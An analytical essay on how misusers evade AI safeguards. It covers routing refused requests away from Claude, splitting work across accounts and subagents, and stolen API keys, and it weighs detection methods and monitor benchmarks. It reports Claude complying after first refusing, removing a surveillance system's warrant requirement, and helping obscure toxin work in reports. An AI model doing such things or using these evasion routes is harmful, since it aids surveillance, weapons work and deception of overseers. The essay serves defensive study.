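Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The developer then added the routing code that Claude had helped write, along with a test that failed if a question Claude normally rejects reached Claude. This is worse for Anthropic than when a user is refused and then tries elsewhere, because Anthropic had discovered the platform by following up a blocked request, and the new routing would keep such requests from reaching Claude.

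Claude's safeguards had blocked the chikungunya proposal, but the project continued, and Claude later helped edit its research outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Similarly, ChatGPT had refused to plan the Takaichi campaign but later received the status report. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The platform's developers, who had paying customers to satisfy, carried out most of the evasion it describes.

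In another of Anthropic's cases, a bird flu researcher moved the whole project, rather than part of it, to Anthropic's weakest class of models because the classifiers on the stronger ones block that kind of work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. This user got much lower-quality help by switching models, but someone who switches to a competitor's best model may not.

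Many people combine models for reasons unrelated to refusals, as an honest marketing department would. The Russian-origin operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. The Bangladeshi operation used Claude, which couldn't produce images, to write image prompts, and the dating-app network GTG-15001 used another company's image model to make profile pictures.

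### Work that comes in ordinary parts

A rough test for concealment is whether the user would have divided the work the same way if there were no safeguards to avoid. ScopeCreep's developer opened a new account for every bug, which is inconvenient, so the developer was almost certainly hiding. In other cases, the harmful project consisted of ordinary tasks from the start. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees involves dual-use requests of this kind, such as translating a text or creating a website.

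The clearest example is GTG-27006, in which a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, probably for Russian government and defense customers. The items included German magnetometers, several thousand solar wafers of a grade used in spacecraft, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic says that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". Legitimate procurement also consists of mundane requests, and Anthropic describes no attempt to split up the work. The deception in the emails was aimed at the suppliers, who were told that the buyer worked for an unnamed research organization.

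Although some of the manager's requests were mundane, Claude also helped write briefings for the manager's director that explicitly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. The briefings acknowledged that direct supply was blocked and explained how the goods would travel through a third country. Any one of them, even in isolation, would have given a safeguard ample evidence of the scheme. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to the briefings.

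Claude refused when the two Iranian units in GTG-34007 openly asked it to profile people, but it built software for both. For one unit, it built a web interface for a case-management system. Most of the work would be the same for a hospital or school, but in this system a person's file recorded their beliefs and criminal record and had a tab marked "action". For the other, it built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility but harvested the identities of social media users. Anthropic doesn't suggest that either unit split up its requests to disguise them. Claude may just have been better at recognizing harmful documents than harmful code.

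A small part of a program can also reveal more than all the rest. GTG-50027, a consultant in Mali, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The edit may have been minor as programming, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it.

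### Agents that divide the work themselves

The operators of GTG-10007, a hacking operation that targeted roughly fifty organizations, routinely ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms". A lead AI agent split up the work of scouting networks and exploiting the ones the operators had entered, then gave the pieces to many subagents to do in parallel. The operators were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates.

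The obvious reason for GTG-10007 to use subagents is speed. Anthropic describes no intent to conceal anything by using them, and the rest of the setup suggests that there was none. The operators saved their target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so that each new session began with the history of the campaign. GTG-87001, by contrast, tried to stop any one session from showing the whole project.

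Such division is also becoming a standard feature of attack tools. Several groups in the September 2026 report used publicly available attack frameworks that include many of the same mechanisms, so a criminal who downloads one may split up the work without thinking about safeguards.

The effect on a safeguard could still be the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether each subagent's job looked legitimate in isolation, as the jobs in the GTG-1002 campaign did, or what instructions the lead agent gave the subagents. If the lead agent passed on only a technical task, a subagent would have had as little information about the campaign as if somebody had hidden it on purpose.

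## How the misuse was detected, and what tests of safeguards add

When no single session shows the whole project, a developer needs other evidence to find it. Developers found several cases through information from outside the conversation, such as a tip from another organization or an internet address the attacker had used before.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic apparently found GTG-2002 through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts search for suspicious activity without waiting for an automated alert. The same method turned up a Chinese hacker who used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. The hacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 types of activity in a standard catalog of attackers' tactics, but automated safeguards still left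 this extensive misuse for a person to find. Anthropic doesn't say how far into the nine months its analysts noticed it.

Anthropic used Clio, its privacy-preserving software for analyzing how people use Claude, to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so a daily review could easily have come too late to stop it.

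Anthropic caught one North Korean group before it sent any prompts. The group tricks software developers into running malware by sending them fake job offers and coding tests. On October 22, 2024, it opened four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the group abandoned the other two. A cover story can't defeat this kind of check because the check doesn't depend on what the user says. However, it can only catch attackers who reuse known addresses or domains. Losing access to Claude also didn't end the campaign, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

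Two of the 2026 cases began with tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company, alerted Anthropic to the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse led Anthropic to a Kenyan user, who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Each company sees only its own share of a user's work. Tips between companies partly make up for this, but one company has to notice something before it can warn another.

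A blocked grant application led Anthropic to the covert service for biologists, which shows that blocking individual requests can be useful even when the user has other ways to get the answer, provided that someone follows up on the block. It's hard to tell which detection method works best overall, because for many cases Anthropic mentions only "internal investigations".

### What the developers changed

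After GTG-2002, Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for that type of activity, and added another detection method to its standard enforcement. It has not said how well the classifier works. The September 2026 report describes several more criminals who had Claude do much of the hacking, so the new measures did not end the practice, but they may have stopped others who do not appear in any report.

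Anthropic also responded to other cases with changes aimed at the specific misuse. After the North Korean remote-worker case, it improved its tools for matching accounts against known attackers' equipment, and after banning a ransomware seller, it added ways to detect malware that users upload or modify. More recently, it launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

Google said in November 2025 that it had disabled attackers' accounts and used what it learned to strengthen both its classifiers and Gemini itself. It didn't publish refusal rates before and after the changes. Those rates would be especially useful for the capture-the-flag pretext, because a model that refuses everyone who mentions a hacking contest will also block real contestants.

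### What the classifiers stopped

The bird flu case is Anthropic's best evidence that a classifier can limit harm without information about the user's intentions. The researcher was studying how a highly dangerous strain adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says its classifiers confined the researcher to these two models, and that neither can do expert-level biology.

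That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't describe any failed attempts by this researcher to use a stronger model. The classifiers also didn't prevent help with study design and data analysis. They reduced the quality of that help, which is a benefit only while the models without strict safeguards remain weak.

In two other cases, researchers used Claude to work on toxins, and the classifier let most of the work through. One built a collection of venom molecules, along with software for optimizing them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the collection also included molecules suited to causing paralysis. The other redesigned several toxins by computer and asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research program.

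Anthropic says the classifier worked as intended, because its purpose is to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds with medical uses. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries. It's unclear whether it would have banned the same researchers in a supported country. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't be the only safeguard in such fields, because it can't reliably detect a user's intent.

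The Chinese surveillance case GTG-14021, which consisted of three operations, shows a different kind of failure. In one operation, Claude refused at first but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions "without intervention". The purpose of some requests was quite plain. A state security bureau wanted the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and its reports labeled major human rights organizations as hostile forces.

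Anthropic mentions no false purpose or deliberate splitting in any of the three cases, and the one role-play prompt it describes had the explicit aim of serving the Chinese state. Giving Claude more of the history wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Claude already had enough information to refuse many of the individual requests.

### Counting flags

A hypothetical example shows what a developer can gain by combining weak signals when users really do split up a project. Suppose a filter flags 5 percent of the requests in a harmful project and 1 percent of ordinary requests, and that the flags are independent. A user who splits a harmful project into 40 requests will get two flags on average. If the filter only blocks the requests it flags, the user still gets about 38 answers.

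Suppose the developer instead investigates every account with at least three flags. If *p* is the chance that the filter flags a request, the chance of at least three flags in 40 requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^40 − 40*p*(1 − *p*)^39 − 780*p*²(1 − *p*)^38.

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no flags, one flag and two flags. The harmful account's chance of reaching three flags is 1 − 0.1285 − 0.2706 − 0.2777, or about 32 percent. An ordinary account's chance is 1 − 0.6690 − 0.2703 − 0.0532, or about 0.75 percent. The harmful account is therefore about 43 times as likely to reach three flags, even though the filter is only 5 times as likely to flag a harmful request as an ordinary one.

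The gain disappears if the user sends each request from a new account, because then no account can have more than one flag. ScopeCreep's developer came close to this by using each account for a single conversation. The AI developer can recover the gain only by linking the accounts.

A single account can also combine the activity of many people. Anthropic found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them used it to draft an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Counting flags on such an account would mix the histories of different customers.

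Even when each account belongs to one person, most accounts that reach three flags may be innocent. If one account in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 accounts the developer would investigate about 32 harmful ones and 750 innocent ones. Automatically banning every account that reaches three flags would therefore be a mistake.

Assuming that flags are independent also makes the example too optimistic. A professional security tester sends many requests that resemble a hacker's. If the filter flags 5 percent of those too, the tester has the same 32 percent chance of being investigated as the hacker, and sending more requests would raise that chance. Counting flags works when harmful users' requests differ slightly from ordinary users' on average, but it can't distinguish between two people whose requests look the same.

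### Tests on longer histories

Controlled tests can supply figures that the developers' reports lack, because the researchers know which users are harmful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refused and that weaker models couldn't answer. For the 50 biology questions, they had a weak model split each question into smaller ones, ask a stronger model those, and combine the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3 percent of the original questions but 42 percent of the smaller ones. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the original questions and 48 percent of the smaller ones.

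This is the comparison missing from the GTG-30006 case, although newer models may behave differently.

The team then tested whether detectors could recognize the fragments. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, scored only 0.60 on fragments, and 0.76 after the team trained it on examples of this attack.

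To use a longer history, Brown and colleagues selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, out of 10 to 400, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the much smaller trained filter. The history seems to help most when the model can reason about how the prompts fit together. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful users mixed in many harmless requests. Brown and colleagues also assumed that the company could link all of a user's requests to that user, which ScopeCreep's developer was trying to prevent.

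A newer test, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), compared monitors on synthetic conversations in which an AI agent carries out tasks. The task-splitting part used 582 harmful conversations and 583 harmless ones. With each monitor allowed to flag up to 10 percent of the harmless conversations, one that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the harmful ones, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96 percent.

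The improvement is large, but 78 percent is surprisingly good for a monitor with no history. It suggests that many of the agent's steps looked harmful by themselves, so this may be an easier test than a carefully split project. A 10 percent false-flag rate would also be very hard for a real service to manage, because it would produce 100,000 flags for every million harmless conversations.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted the flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The first flag was well timed in 17 percent of harmful cases for the monitor that read whole conversations, 33 percent for the one that read single messages, and about 50 percent for the best monitor. Nearly all the badly timed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may be fine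 if it leads to a quiet review, but if it stops the conversation, the user loses help with work that isn't yet harmful.

The monitors also flagged many conversations in which nothing harmful happened. The researchers copied harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had first done something harmful. Most of the models tested as monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies, even when told to judge what the agent did. Someone investigating misuse might want to know about refused requests, as Anthropic did with the grant application. But if flags led to automatic blocks, some people would be blocked for requests that the model had already correctly refused.

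### Tests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that combines evidence from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has enough warning signs, another model examines the related requests together. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic.

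The team hid split-up hacking tasks among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 66 percent of the attacks and refused something in 1.5 percent of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55 percent. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent at a false-alarm rate of 2.4 to 3.1 percent, and the ordinary one caught 75 percent at 2.7 percent.

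A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large. The test also leaves out the hardest part of the capture-the-flag case, because the researchers got clear labels by treating hacking-contest exercises as forbidden and drawing the harmless traffic from coding agents and web conversations. A company whose customers include real contestants and security testers would find it much harder to tell them from attackers.

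Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep trying, even an ideal monitor of the requests can't reliably stop split-up tasks while wrongly blocking very few people. They conclude that the service needs another safeguard, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

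Developers have some evidence that was not available to these monitors. The fake North Korean recruiters gave themselves away by where they connected from, and Anthropic found a second group of accounts in the GTG-14022 case through shared infrastructure. The tests may therefore underestimate what a company can do against careless attackers.

### The costs of watching more

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and that description becomes more accurate when the monitor reviews longer user histories. A company that combines months of requests can learn a lot about someone's health or work, most of it irrelevant to misuse.

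The people affected may not know that they are using the company's model. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly forwarded requests from customers of its Kimi model to Claude. One customer, an engineer, exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. Anthropic rightly reports this as a privacy problem caused by Moonshot, but Anthropic's investigation also let it see the material.

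Some services promise not to retain data, which a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want. The covert service for biologists relied on such an arrangement, and its customers kept reaching Claude that way even after the bans. A classifier can still check requests as they arrive, but reviewers can't read them afterward.

As a compromise, the developer could keep the number of flags on each account and delete the text. In the invented example, that number is enough to decide which accounts to investigate, but not to tell the hacker from the security tester. For that, the developer would have to ask the user for an explanation or start keeping the text from then on.

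Mistakes by safeguards also harm honest researchers. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not report how many legitimate biologists its classifiers block, so it's impossible to say whether the protection is worth the lost research.

### Verified users

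Anthropic's approach for biology is to give advanced capabilities only to people it has checked, which it calls "the only safe way" to offer them. A verified researcher could get help that a classifier would block for an unverified user. Verification would also make account-level monitoring more effective, because a banned user couldn't return as easily under a new name.

For less sensitive uses, Anthropic already requires some users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, and bans those who fail. This is less intrusive than checking everyone, but it misses users who are careful enough to show no such signs.

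The bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, might well have passed an identity check in a supported country. Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

A program for trusted users also needs a way to decide who qualifies. An established university can vouch for its staff more easily than an independent scientist can vouch for themselves, and people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve would presumably be excluded. These exclusions may be acceptable for the most dangerous biology, where few people need the help and a mistake could be catastrophic, but they are harder to justify for ordinary programming, which millions of people do.

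Attackers can also take over access that someone else obtained honestly. A hacktivist in the September 2026 report, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and mixed the attack traffic with the key owners' traffic. Another criminal, GTG-50020, stole keys from a company that worked with AI models and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to reach it failed. Companies would still have to monitor verified accounts, since a sudden change in an account's requests may be the first sign that someone else is using it.
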